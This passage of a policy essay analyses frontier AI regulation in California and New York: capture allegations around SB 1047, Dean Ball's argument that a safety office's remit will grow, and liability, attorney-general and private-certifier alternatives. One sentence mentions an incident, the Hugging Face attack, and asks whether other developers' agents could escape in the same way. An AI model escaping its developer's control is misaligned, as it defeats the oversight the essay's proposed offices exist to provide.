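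Some of the critics had financial interests in AI companies. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator, another prominent opponent, owned stakes in OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Li had co-founded an AI company, World Labs, with backing from Andreessen Horowitz. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a 2024 article on AI policy did not disclose the for-profit affiliations of five of its 17 authors, including a World Labs co-founder. Li and the article's lead author, Rishi Bommasani, later worked on the California report that Newsom requested. These interests do not make the critics' arguments wrong, but readers were entitled to know about them.

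### The charge that safety groups would control the office

The opposite accusation concerned the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. Pirate Wires (2024) reported in July that the center had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of the movement's members worry that AI could cause human extinction. A later Pirate Wires article, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, claimed that the center had drafted the bill "in all but name" and predicted that official guidance under the bill would be impossible for open-source developers to follow. Critics feared that people with the same funders and beliefs would staff the new office and write its rules.

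The most specific allegation was about Dan Hendrycks, the center's director. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety tools that launched publicly the week the first article appeared. Pirate Wires suggested that Gray Swan could supply the data auditors would need under the bill. On July 25, Gray Swan (2024) replied that it was not an auditing company, would not become one, and took no position on SB 1047. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten valued the stake at about $20 million. The critics were right to raise the potential conflict, and Hendrycks's decision to give up the stake was a convincing answer.

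Helping to draft a bill is normal for a sponsor and does not amount to capture. A lawyer for the center's lobbying arm told Pirate Wires that the center set up the arm partly because Wiener had contacted them. The bill had two other sponsors, the youth group Encode Justice and the progressive group Economic Security Project Action, which proposed the public computing cluster.

The fear about staffing had a precedent. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy had helped fund fellowships that placed AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation replied that it played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. Pirate Wires made a prediction about the California office but gave no evidence of a plan. The August board had a seat for an AI safety expert, and its conflict rule covered only financial interests in regulated companies, so a member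 paid from a foundation grant could have complied with it. Requiring members to disclose their major funders would have closed that gap.

The charge of capture is weakest on the public interest. Astral Codex Ten reports that Californians backed SB 1047 by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording the bill's supporters and opponents had agreed on. The poll covered the whole bill, so it shows little about how people would have wanted the office to behave. But the result makes it hard to argue that campaigners were moving the state far from what its residents wanted.

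Similar accusations resurfaced in October 2025, when David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some safety groups were serving themselves or billionaire backers. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that the groups called the allegations an attempt to intimidate critics.

### Whether the August amendments were capture

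Eleveld and Jaisimha founded the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI safeguards. In *California SB 1047* (2024), they accused the technology lobby of turning "a watchdog into a lapdog". They objected most to the amendments' new limit on penalties before harm occurs, which they compared to holding an oil company responsible for negligent drilling only after a spill. Calvin described the same amendments as the result of productive conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers.

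Anthropic's influence on the bill is beyond dispute, but it is hard to show that the public lost. Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, asked for changes, and Wiener then removed the Division and weakened the penalties. That satisfies much of the third test. The amendments removed the only office with a duty to review developers' filings, but in exchange they required more publication and stricter audits. Someone who thinks the state must be able to fine developers before an accident will see a clear loss, while someone who trusts public scrutiny more than a small state office may not.

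Intent is also in doubt. Carpenter and Moss count influence as capture only if companies knowingly push policy away from the public interest, and nothing published shows that Anthropic believed its changes would make the public less safe. They add that changes made by elected legislators are less likely to count as capture than a regulator quietly backing down, because voters can respond to them. Capture is therefore unproven by their standard, but under Wei and colleagues' looser definition the amendments could be weak corrosive capture, since even the amended bill would have imposed duties where California had none. Eleveld and Jaisimha themselves hoped the bill would become a foundation for stronger laws.

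Newsom's veto of SB 1047 also drew suspicion. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, pointed to the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to the campaign against removing Newsom from office in 2021 and had apparently lobbied against the bill. This is a reason to investigate, but it does not show why Newsom vetoed the bill.

### Whether a seat for industry is capture

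SB 1047 reserved one seat on its board for the AI industry. This would not have been capture by itself, because one member could not have carried a vote. That member might have stopped the others from approving a rule that made no technical sense, but colleagues without the same knowledge might also have deferred to the member too readily.

Research on the FDA's advisory committees suggests that the members to worry about are those with financial ties to only one company. In a 2014 *Milbank Quarterly* paper, Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined 15 years of votes by the committees' outside experts on whether to recommend new drugs. Members without financial ties voted for the drug company's position about 52% of the time, compared with 63% for members whose only ties were to that company. Members who had served on that company's advisory board and no competitor's did so 84% of the time. Members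 with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. Companies may choose advisers who already favour their products, so the money may not explain the whole difference.

On this evidence, a retired engineer who had worked for several developers would be a safer choice than a current employee of one. The August bill's conflict rule favored that kind of appointment. The June bill had no such rule. Under it, California's general conflict-of-interest law would usually have required an employee to sit out decisions that materially affected the employer, but that law makes some allowance for members appointed to represent an industry.

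### Research on capture in AI policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024, just as Wiener was introducing SB 1047. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They showed each expert a list of ways in which companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Their final list has 15 mechanisms, including these:

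| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agenda-setting** | Decide which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| **Advocacy** | Lobby, hold private meetings and testify | 13 |
| **Academic capture** | Fund or promote researchers who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| **Information management** | Withhold or selectively release information | 9 |
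| **Status** | Benefit from policymakers' respect for technical experts and executives | 7 |
| **Donations and gifts** | Give to campaigns or officials | 4 |
| **Information overload** | Swamp officials with comments | 1 |
| **Private threats** | Threaten lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US AI policy, although many worried about the industry's influence. A majority feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them said barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. These answers fit corrosive capture much better than Stigler's theory, and they are evidence against the charge that SB 1047 was a plot by large developers.

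The counts show what experts worried about, not how often each tactic works. The sample was small, the researchers chose it partly for convenience, and it included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation. If specialists disagree that much about the public interest, people will often disagree about whether a particular policy goes against it.

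Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection the researchers had assembled because the articles seemed relevant to capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms, with at least one in 89 of the articles. The most common justification for the mechanisms, found in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

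The researchers say they did not try to measure the extent of capture, though those numbers may seem to show that it is widespread. The mechanisms they list include lobbying, exaggerating what AI can do and breaking existing laws, all of which can happen without a change in policy. The choice of articles also made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection and 3% of the Reuters sample.

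Two people labelled each article independently. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. This suggests that even trained readers struggle to tell the mechanisms apart. The list can help an investigator decide what to look for, but it cannot support the researchers' conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. The Reuters sample also omitted the summer of 2024, when the fight over SB 1047 was at its height.

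### Election spending on AI laws

Only four of the experts interviewed in early 2024 considered donations important, but companies and investors have since spent heavily on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That would have funded the Frontier Model Division for 18 years at the upper estimate of its cost, $10 million a year. The donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and Anthropic, and they do not all want the same laws.

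The largest network, Leading the Future, gets much of its money from Brockman and from investors in OpenAI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says its side wants to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who push them. Its main rival, Public First, supports AI safeguards. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026, and in July that arm launched a $15 million project to win over Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that groups on both sides have also spent money on state legislative elections.

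The clearest link to a state law is the campaign over Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. When he ran for Congress, the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, 42% of their primary spending. He lost in June 2026. The figures come from Sledge's analysis of campaign finance records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), which is summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Sledge also found that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, and the network did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

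An expensive defeat could frighten other legislators away from AI bills, which would be corrosive capture if it left the public less safe. That does not seem to have happened in New York so far. Four months after Bores lost, two of the state's legislators introduced RAISE Act 2.0, which is much stricter than his law. The earlier weakening of the RAISE Act is more suspicious. Hochul and legislators agreed to it in December 2025, a month after Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. But Hochul had her own objections to the bill, and the timing alone cannot show whether those or the group's campaign mattered more. Legislators elsewhere may have quietly dropped plans for AI bills, but no study has yet measured how many.

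The networks also seem to have found that openly defending AI companies can backfire. Sledge reports that they changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties, and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races.

### Safeguards against capture

Pham-Kanter's findings support rules against conflicts of interest, especially exclusive ties to one company. The hope of a future job also appears to affect officials' decisions. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient toward other potential employers. The patents they granted were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

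Limits on job-switching have drawbacks, however. Marc Law and Cheryl Long found in 2011 that state utility commissioners bound by such limits were less likely to move to the private sector, but also had less expertise and served shorter terms. An AI regulator would already struggle to match private salaries, so it might do better with a narrow rule, such as a one-year ban on joining a company whose reports the official reviewed, than with a ban on working in the industry.

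There is less evidence for publishing officials' contacts with companies. Most of Wei and colleagues' experts doubted that transparency rules were enough to curb industry influence, and one expected disclosing lobbyists' meetings to be slightly effective at best. But publication helps outsiders test an accusation of capture, because they can compare what a company asked for with what the regulator did.

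SB 1047 and the RAISE Act contained few of these safeguards, though general state laws fill some of the gaps:

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 1047, August 2024 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conflicts of interest** | No rule in the bill | Board members may have no financial interest in a regulated company | No rule in the act |
| **Later jobs** | No rule in the bill; state law limits lobbying of a former agency for one year | Same as June | No rule in the act; state law bars appearing before a former agency for two years |
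| **Published contacts** | Public board meetings under state law, but no record of private contacts | Same as June | No rule in the act; a state database lists many meetings about regulations |

The post-employment laws mainly stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues. They do not generally stop a DIGIT employee from leaving to write safety frameworks for a developer, and the hope of such a job might make an official lenient.

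Private auditors need safeguards too, because the companies they inspect choose and pay them. An auditor who upsets a client may lose the next contract. The August version of SB 1047 regulated auditors but did not let the state choose them. Letting the state choose would have removed the temptation to go easy on clients.

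## The argument that a regulator's remit will grow

Groups other than AI companies and safety campaigners might want to use a frontier AI regulator. Teachers, doctors and lawyers may want protection from AI, and an office with power over the most capable models could help them get it. In his June 2024 essay *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Dean Ball argued that an office created to prevent catastrophes would probably end up policing ordinary uses of AI. Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, feared this would happen over time however well SB 1047's supporters wrote the law, and did not accuse them of planning it.

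### From catastrophes to classrooms

Ball objected to any law that regulates AI models rather than what people do with them. His argument has six steps:

1. Within 10 to 20 years, AI will threaten the incomes of groups with political influence. This is a prediction.
2. Regulators respond to pressure from such groups, or from politicians who depend on them. This is a general claim about government, and few people would dispute it.
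3. The office will have little to do. If AI catastrophes are common, bodies such as the FBI will step in, and if they are rare, officials will wait for dangerous models that never arrive. This is a prediction, combined with a claim that the bill gave the office little work beyond filing.
4. The same general-purpose models will serve schools, law firms and hospitals, because large general models tend to beat specialised ones. This is a prediction about technology.
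5. Officials who want to help will find grounds to act in the powers they already have. This depends on the text of the bill.
6. Legislators will reward them with more staff and authority. This is a prediction.

In Ball's example, many parents start teaching their children at home with AI, or choose private schools that use it to cut costs. Public schools lose pupils, some close, and staff lose their jobs. Teachers' unions are among the most powerful political groups in California, so politicians treat even the threat of closures and layoffs as an emergency. The AI tutors run on models that the Frontier Model Division oversees.

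Legislators and unions start asking the Division whether the models are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum, and what happens if a child asks how to make a bomb. The Division has no authority over most of this, but it employs the state's experts on frontier models, and legislators control its budget. Its staff therefore reread the developer's safety certification and decide that the company cannot give reasonable assurance that its model is safe. Their stated concern is mass casualties, but their real objection is that the developer competes with the schools. The Division sends the company a stern letter, then perhaps issues a subpoena and sues. While a judge considers the case, grateful legislators expand the Division's powers.

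### What the bill allowed

The essay appeared in the same week that Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) urged Congress, in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, to take the regulation of AI models away from the states. The Assembly Privacy Committee redesigned the Division that same week, and Ball seems to have drawn on two versions of SB 1047. He quoted a phrase about a reasonable margin of safety that was in the bill's June 5 text but that the committee deleted. He also wrote that the Division could lower the threshold for fine-tuned models, which only the committee's new text allowed. The June 5 text fixed that threshold at 25% of the computing power used to train the original model.

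Ball was right that the new text set no minimum cost for fine-tuned models, but he exaggerated when he wrote that the Division could change the threshold "at will", because a change would have required a formal regulation. The committee's analysis also called the Division's discretion "considerably constrained", because its thresholds had to target the models posing the greatest risk of critical harm. Ball saw no reason why the Division could not set a separate threshold for education or legal services, but this requirement was one, unless officials could link models for those uses to critical harm such as mass casualties.

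Even if the bill had covered a tutoring model, the developer's duties would have concerned critical harms, which had to involve mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage or something comparably severe. A biased history lesson would not have met that threshold. The bill also excluded harm from information that was publicly accessible elsewhere, which would have ruled out most answers to a curious child.

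But coverage alone would have required a small education company to write a safety protocol, certify its compliance every year under penalty of perjury and, from 2028, pay for audits. Those requirements could have driven it out of the market, whatever the officials' motives. The June text supports this part of Ball's example better than the rest.

His description of officials putting certifications in a filing cabinet fits the bill's text less well, because the Division also had to revise thresholds, accredit auditors and publish incident reports. The bill gave the Division no power to subpoena records or sue, so the plot against the AI tutors would have needed the attorney general's help. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because the attorney general is an elected politician and may be easier for a teachers' union to influence than an appointed official would be.

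By the end of August, a lawsuit over a tutoring company's paperwork would have had little chance of succeeding, because legislators had removed two of the powers the example relied on. The bill now covered a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, as Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) explained. Legislators had also largely removed penalties for poor precautions that had caused no harm.

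### Replies to Ball

A narrow definition of harm protects companies only until legislators widen it. Ball expected them to do so because people's ideas of what makes AI dangerous would change and would differ between groups. In the meantime, courts could stop an office from exceeding its powers, but he could answer that an investigation does damage long before a judge rules. A start-up that receives a threatening letter may drop a product rather than spend a year defending it.

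A more serious objection to Ball's argument is that legislators can restrict ordinary uses of AI without a frontier regulator. In 2025 Nevada and Illinois passed laws that stop chatbots from providing mental health therapy. Illinois gave enforcement to the department that already licenses therapists, almost a year before the state had a frontier AI law. California passed a law on companion chatbots that autumn. If a threatened profession can already turn to its licensing board, abolishing a frontier office would do little to protect AI companies from such restrictions.

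Ball himself cites the therapy laws as "ugly interest group politics". They are good evidence for his first two steps, although worry about chatbots giving dangerous advice to vulnerable people may also explain them. They are poor evidence for the fifth step, because legislators acted openly and by statute. Ball would probably reply that an existing office makes such restrictions easier, because an official can send a letter without anyone else's approval, while a new law needs majorities in two houses and a governor's signature.

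Political pressure can also shrink a regulator's reach. The California Privacy Protection Agency gave up most of its draft rules on automated decisions after the governor and a business lobby objected. Ball's argument holds only if teachers or doctors push harder than the AI companies and their customers do. That may happen in some fields, but he gives no reason to expect it in general.

A reader who shared Ball's fears replied beneath his essay that a modest law might prevent a much worse one. If a scandal broke out, perhaps over a teacher who used AI to hide the abuse of students, an existing office would adjust a little to look responsive. Without such an office, the reader argued, politicians would panic and write new rules that were broader and just as open to pressure from interest groups. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, also argued against Ball and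 other critics. He thought SB 1047 and the RAISE Act were far better than the average AI bill, so defeating them would probably lead to a worse law or none.

Events so far support Ball's view on this point. In California, the defeat of SB 1047 led to SB 53, a lighter law. New York did pass a modest law, but legislators proposed the much stricter RAISE Act 2.0 before that law took effect. Neither state is a full test, because neither has faced the kind of public scandal the reader described, and the New York proposal may not pass. But a modest law evidently does not satisfy everyone who wants a strong one, and an existing office is a convenient place to put new powers.

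### Why Ball supported SB 53

Ball backed SB 53 in 2025, though he still disliked its compute threshold. He explained his support in an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. He said that SB 1047's last amendments had already moved him closer to supporting that bill. About a month later, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and he concluded that dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner than he had thought.

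When asked, he said he still worried that interest groups would take over an office meant to deal with catastrophes, and he called SB 1047's original idea of a body overseeing the leading developers "very dangerous". His position is consistent, since SB 53 created no such body. He would rather have private organisations supervise developers under government charter.

Ball also conceded that the politics of AI had been healthier than he expected, and that society might be right to protect some human jobs from AI. He wanted people to make that choice deliberately, without misusing a safety regulator to do it. On that view, the main danger is that officials will restrict AI under a pretext. A legislature that openly debates AI in schools and then limits it has not done what Ball warned about, even if he would dislike the result.

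### Whether the office would be idle

No American frontier AI office has operated long enough to show how much work it would have. DIGIT's duties begin on January 1, 2027. California's Office of Emergency Services has received incident reports under SB 53 since January 2026, but its first public report is not due until January 1, 2027. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as starting with transparency and building up evidence, though the public has seen little of that evidence so far.

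Ball considers two cases, a catastrophe and a year in which nothing happens. The main incident on record, the Hugging Face attack that Narayan described, falls between them. The police might ask who broke the law. A specialist office would also need to find out whether another developer's agents could escape in the same way, which could keep several experts busy for months.

Routine work would take less time. If New York has eight large developers and each sends DIGIT a summary of its internal risks every quarter, the office will receive 32 a year. An examiner who spent two weeks on each would need 64 weeks, so two people could read them all in a year and have time left over. Incident reports, registrations and rule-making would give those two people enough to do, but a much larger office might run short of work. In 2024 California's Department of Technology wanted 24 permanent positions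 for the Division and the state's public computing cluster together.

The RAISE Act's narrow definition of an incident makes it more likely that the regulator's staff will have too little to do. Under that definition, OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face attack. Legislators who define harm narrowly to keep an office from expanding its remit therefore also leave it with fewer cases, and Ball thinks a shortage of cases will lead it to expand. Requiring companies to report near misses would give the staff relevant work without giving them authority over schools.

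### Trucks and chemical accidents

The history of the Interstate Commerce Commission supports Ball's argument. Congress created it in 1887 to regulate railroads. By the 1920s trucks were taking the railroads' freight, and the railroads wanted the government to regulate their new competitors. In 1932 the commission itself recommended regulating trucks, and the Motor Carrier Act of 1935 gave it the power to do so. Existing truckers could keep their routes, but a newcomer had to prove that the public needed its service, and established carriers could object. Congress did not substantially relax these rules until 1980.

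As in Ball's example, a new technology threatened an influential industry, and an agency that already had relevant expertise gained power over the technology. But Congress granted that power by statute after a decade of debate; officials did not get it by stretching their old powers. Most states had also begun regulating trucks by then, without the commission's help. Congress might well have regulated trucks even if the commission had never existed.

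The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board is a counterexample, and it is more like a frontier AI office because its purpose is to learn from industrial disasters. Congress established it in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, and it began work in 1998. It investigates accidents and recommends changes, but cannot fine companies or order them to act on its findings. The 1990 law also directed it to issue a regulation requiring companies to report accidental chemical releases. It had not done so by February 2019, when a federal judge gave it a year to comply, and the regulation took effect in March 2020. Officials trying to expand their remit would be unlikely to have left that power unused for two decades.

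The board had a small staff and plenty of accidents to investigate, so it was never idle in the way Ball imagined. Two agencies are also too few to show how often remits grow. But the contrast between them suggests which offices are worth taking over. The commission could keep a competitor off the road, which was valuable to the railroads. The chemical board had no comparable power. DIGIT is now closer to the board, because it cannot refuse to register a company that files properly and pays. If RAISE Act 2.0 let DIGIT limit developers' computing power, a threatened profession might want to use that authority.

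### What to look for in New York

Judging the prediction requires knowing DIGIT's original remit, which is unclear. Governor Hochul pitched it as a body to enforce a whole set of AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). National Law Review linked its planned work to laws on social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots. The RAISE Act, however, tasks the office only with carrying out that act. If legislators later give it responsibility for the chatbot laws, that would be weak evidence of the drift Ball described, because they would be completing Hochul's original plan.

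Stronger powers over catastrophic risk, such as the "kill switch" that Spangler reported Hochul was considering, would not confirm his prediction either. They would make DIGIT more powerful without changing its purpose. More telling evidence would come from what happens after a profession complains about AI:

| | For the prediction | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| **DIGIT's rules** | Companies must report on classroom, medical or legal uses that have no link to catastrophic risk | Rules stay limited to catastrophic risk while disputes about those uses continue |
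| **Lawsuits** | The attorney general sues the developer over a minor fault in its safety framework | The attorney general relies on consumer or licensing law |
| **New statutes** | Legislators put DIGIT in charge of the profession's use of AI | Legislators give the job to the education department or a licensing board |

The lawsuits may deserve the most attention. The attorney general's new AI unit will enforce both the RAISE Act and laws on chatbots that harm children, so the same lawyers will handle catastrophic risks and everyday complaints. If a company is under pressure over its chatbot, they might also examine its safety framework. That would be legitimate if the framework were deficient, so a single case would prove little, but a pattern of suing only unpopular companies would be stronger evidence.

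Outsiders will be able to see the rules, lawsuits and statutes, but may not see the letters and telephone calls that Ball's example begins with. *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025) reported that the office would publish annual reports, and the first is due in 2028. If those reports listed how often DIGIT asked companies for information and on what subjects, readers could spot a change of purpose early. A reassuring first report would not refute Ball, because he was writing about the next 10 to 20 years.

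An inactive office should not count as a success either. New York City began enforcing a law on automated hiring tools in July 2023. A state audit in December 2025 called the enforcement "ineffective" and found that 75% of calls to the city's helpline about the tools had gone to the wrong place, according to Braidwood (2026). If DIGIT neglected its work in the same way, it would stay out of the schools but miss the dangers it exists to find.

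## Oversight without a new agency

Many opponents of the Frontier Model Division accepted that someone should oversee frontier developers, but wanted courts, prosecutors, private certifiers or the federal government to do it. Under each of these alternatives, someone still has to decide how careful a developer must be. The same questions therefore arise as with a state regulator: who writes the standards, who pays, who can remove the people in charge, and what stops companies from influencing them.

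### Liability after harm

Anthropic, which SB 1047 would have regulated, made the fullest case for replacing the Division with liability. In a July 23 letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the company offered to support the bill if legislators removed the Division and made many other changes (Anthropic, 2024). It agreed that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but objected to letting the state set and enforce standards before any harm had occurred.

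Anthropic's main reason was that the science was too immature. Its executives had spent months drafting the company's safety policy, the first in the industry, and still found many ambiguities when they applied it to a product launch. Officials writing rules for every company could easily require precautions that did not work. Anthropic also called the Division's mandate "broad yet vague" and warned that officials with a political agenda might harm start-ups and independent developers. It noted that state agencies had no experience building frontier models.

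The warning about vagueness was more apt for the March version of the bill than for the July one, which only required developers to consider the Division's guidance. Hiring could have fixed the lack of experience, although state salaries would have made that hard. The point about immature science was a good one in 2024, and Anthropic built its proposal on it:

1. A company that spends more than $100 million training a model writes and publishes a safety and security protocol. The state has no say in its contents.
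2. Before any harm, the state can act only if the company fails to write, publish or follow its protocol, makes materially false statements about it, or creates an imminent catastrophic risk.
3. After a catastrophe, a court considers the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the company took reasonable care. If a defect in it materially contributed, the company shares liability, even if someone else used the model to do the damage.

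Suppose a terrorist uses a model to help make a biological weapon, and the victims' families sue the developer. If they could show that the company's protocol omitted a test most competitors ran, and that the test would probably have revealed the danger, the company would likely lose. Anthropic expected the threat of such lawsuits to make developers careful without an official telling them how.

Its plan left the state one small rule-making power. As evidence accumulated, the Government Operations Agency could raise the bill's thresholds, exempting companies from the law, but could not lower them.

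#### Anthropic's change of mind

Legislators made many of these changes in August. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. The company still worried that the Government Operations Agency could issue binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with a duty as open-ended as "reasonable care". It also worried that the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction before any harm had occurred.

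In its August letter, Anthropic conceded that if companies only had to publish their plans, one could announce very weak precautions and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It suggested adding liability, private regulators or insurance requirements. It also thought that detailed government rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established.

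Less than two years later, Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for regulation in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Independent experts would test the most powerful models, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. The timing is close to the timetable in the August letter, so the essay does not show that the July argument was insincere. But anyone who uses that argument against a regulator today has to explain why the science is still too immature when the company that made the argument no longer thinks it is.

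#### When a company cannot pay

Damages compensate people only after a disaster, and they cannot undo deaths. Supporters of liability answer that the prospect of paying damages prevents disasters, but that depends on the company having enough to lose.

Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and reduces the chance of a $400 billion catastrophe by one in a thousand. It prevents $400 million of expected damage, so it is worth the money to society. But a developer worth $20 billion cannot lose more than $20 billion, so the precaution saves its owners only $20 million on average. They would skip it on financial grounds. The precaution would pay for itself only at a company with at least $200 billion to lose. Some technology companies are worth far more than that, so the objection is weaker for them than for a young developer with a powerful model and few assets.

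The economist Steven Shavell argued in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984 that liability works better than regulation where companies know more about the risks than officials do and where regulation is expensive to run. Regulation works better where companies could not pay for all the harm or might never be sued. Frontier AI fits both descriptions. Developers know their models best, but a catastrophe could bankrupt them, and if an attacker had used several models, victims would struggle to prove which one had helped. Shavell concluded that a complete solution would combine liability and regulation.

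Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap. US nuclear operators, for example, must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. An insurer would have its own reasons to inspect a developer's precautions. But insurers set prices from past losses, and they have no record of AI catastrophes.

#### Ball's objections to liability

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) worries that liability would hurt developers too much. Judges and randomly chosen jurors would write the first safety standards, in whatever order accidents led to cases. Most lawsuits end in dismissal or settlement, so they would give other companies little guidance. Lawyers would tend to sue the richest company involved, which might not be the most culpable. Ball also cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in injury cases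 reaches victims, compared with 85% under a federal programme that compensates people injured by vaccines.

Ball and Anthropic disagree most sharply over who should be responsible for misuse. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, where a phone company does not pay when a customer uses its lines to commit fraud. Anthropic accepted that courts would not, and should not, blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist's plans, but argued that AI is different because developers can train it to refuse.

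Anthropic has the better argument when a developer runs the model on its own servers, since the developer can refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious use. Ball's comparison is stronger for open models, because users can remove the safeguards after downloading them. Ball warns that courts might then hold developers of open models liable no matter how careful they were, since a company that kept its model private could always have done more to prevent misuse.

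Liability also relies on unelected decision-makers. Companies would write the first standards, and judges and jurors would revise them after an accident. California voters can remove judges, but jurors serve for one case and answer to nobody afterwards. Jurors are hard to capture because nobody knows in advance who will serve, but companies can protect themselves in other ways, such as settling an embarrassing case before trial or lobbying legislators to cap damages. Anthropic's complaint about inexperienced officials applies even more to jurors, although jurors have the advantage of knowing what went wrong.

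### Published plans and an elected attorney general

California's SB 53 resembles the first two parts of Anthropic's July proposal. Large developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, and the attorney general can sue those that break them. The law also gives developers 15 days to report incidents, which Anthropic had requested in place of 72 hours.

Forty-three states, including California and New York, elect their attorney general. Voters in those states can remove the person who decides whom to sue, which answers the literal complaint that regulators are unelected. But an attorney general also handles crime, consumer fraud, civil rights and lawsuits against the federal government. A voter who approves of that other work is unlikely to vote against the attorney general over a neglected safety framework. Besley and Coate made a similar point about governors who appoint utility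 regulators.

Election also gives the attorney general a reason to care about publicity. Eliot Spitzer and Andrew Cuomo both went from attorney general of New York to governor. A lawsuit against an unpopular AI company attracts more attention than months spent reading safety frameworks. Siddhartha Bandyopadhyay and Bryan McCannon found signs of a similar effect among elected prosecutors in North Carolina, in a study published in *Public Choice* in 2014. When prosecutors faced pressure to win re-election, a larger share of their convictions came from jury trials, and the average sentences they obtained were lighter. This would make sense if they took cases to trial partly for publicity. These were local criminal cases, so they are only suggestive evidence about AI oversight.

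Political ambition can also make an attorney general too lenient. In 2014 the *New York Times* published an investigation by Eric Lipton into how corporate lobbyists courted state attorneys general with campaign contributions and invitations to resort conferences, and persuaded some to drop investigations or settle on terms that favoured the companies. AI companies and investors now spend heavily on elections, and an attorney general's race costs much less than a national campaign.

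The design of the law does more to limit politically motivated lawsuits than electing the attorney general does. Under SB 53, the attorney general has to convince a judge that a company broke its own framework or another specific duty. That leaves less room for an opportunistic case than a general duty of reasonable care would, but it also protects a company whose framework promises very little. Voters can remove an attorney general more easily than a regulator, but they probably wouldn't do so over AI.

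### Private certifiers

Ball proposes letting private organisations set the safety standards, under government supervision. He took much of the idea from a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It would work like this:

1. Legislators create a commission that licenses private standards bodies. Each must show technical and legal expertise and independence from the industry.
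2. A developer may choose to join one of these bodies, which publishes its standards and audits the developer every year.
3. A certified developer gains protection from injury lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models.
4. The commission periodically audits each private body and decides whether to renew its licence.
5. A developer that has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent cannot use the protection.
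6. The private body can withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks its standards.
7. The commission can revoke the licence of a private body that has been negligent, for example by ignoring violations.

Ball wants several private bodies to compete, so that they find cheaper and better methods of oversight, perhaps using AI for much of the monitoring. Some might specialise in open models or robotics.

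Ball's plan avoids a conventional regulator but still creates a new public body. In a state version, this commission might include the attorney general, university leaders and members chosen by the governor and legislature. Ball would let it investigate and revoke licences, but would not give it broad power to make rules, because he fears that its mission would grow. The detailed standards would come from people who are neither elected nor appointed by elected officials.

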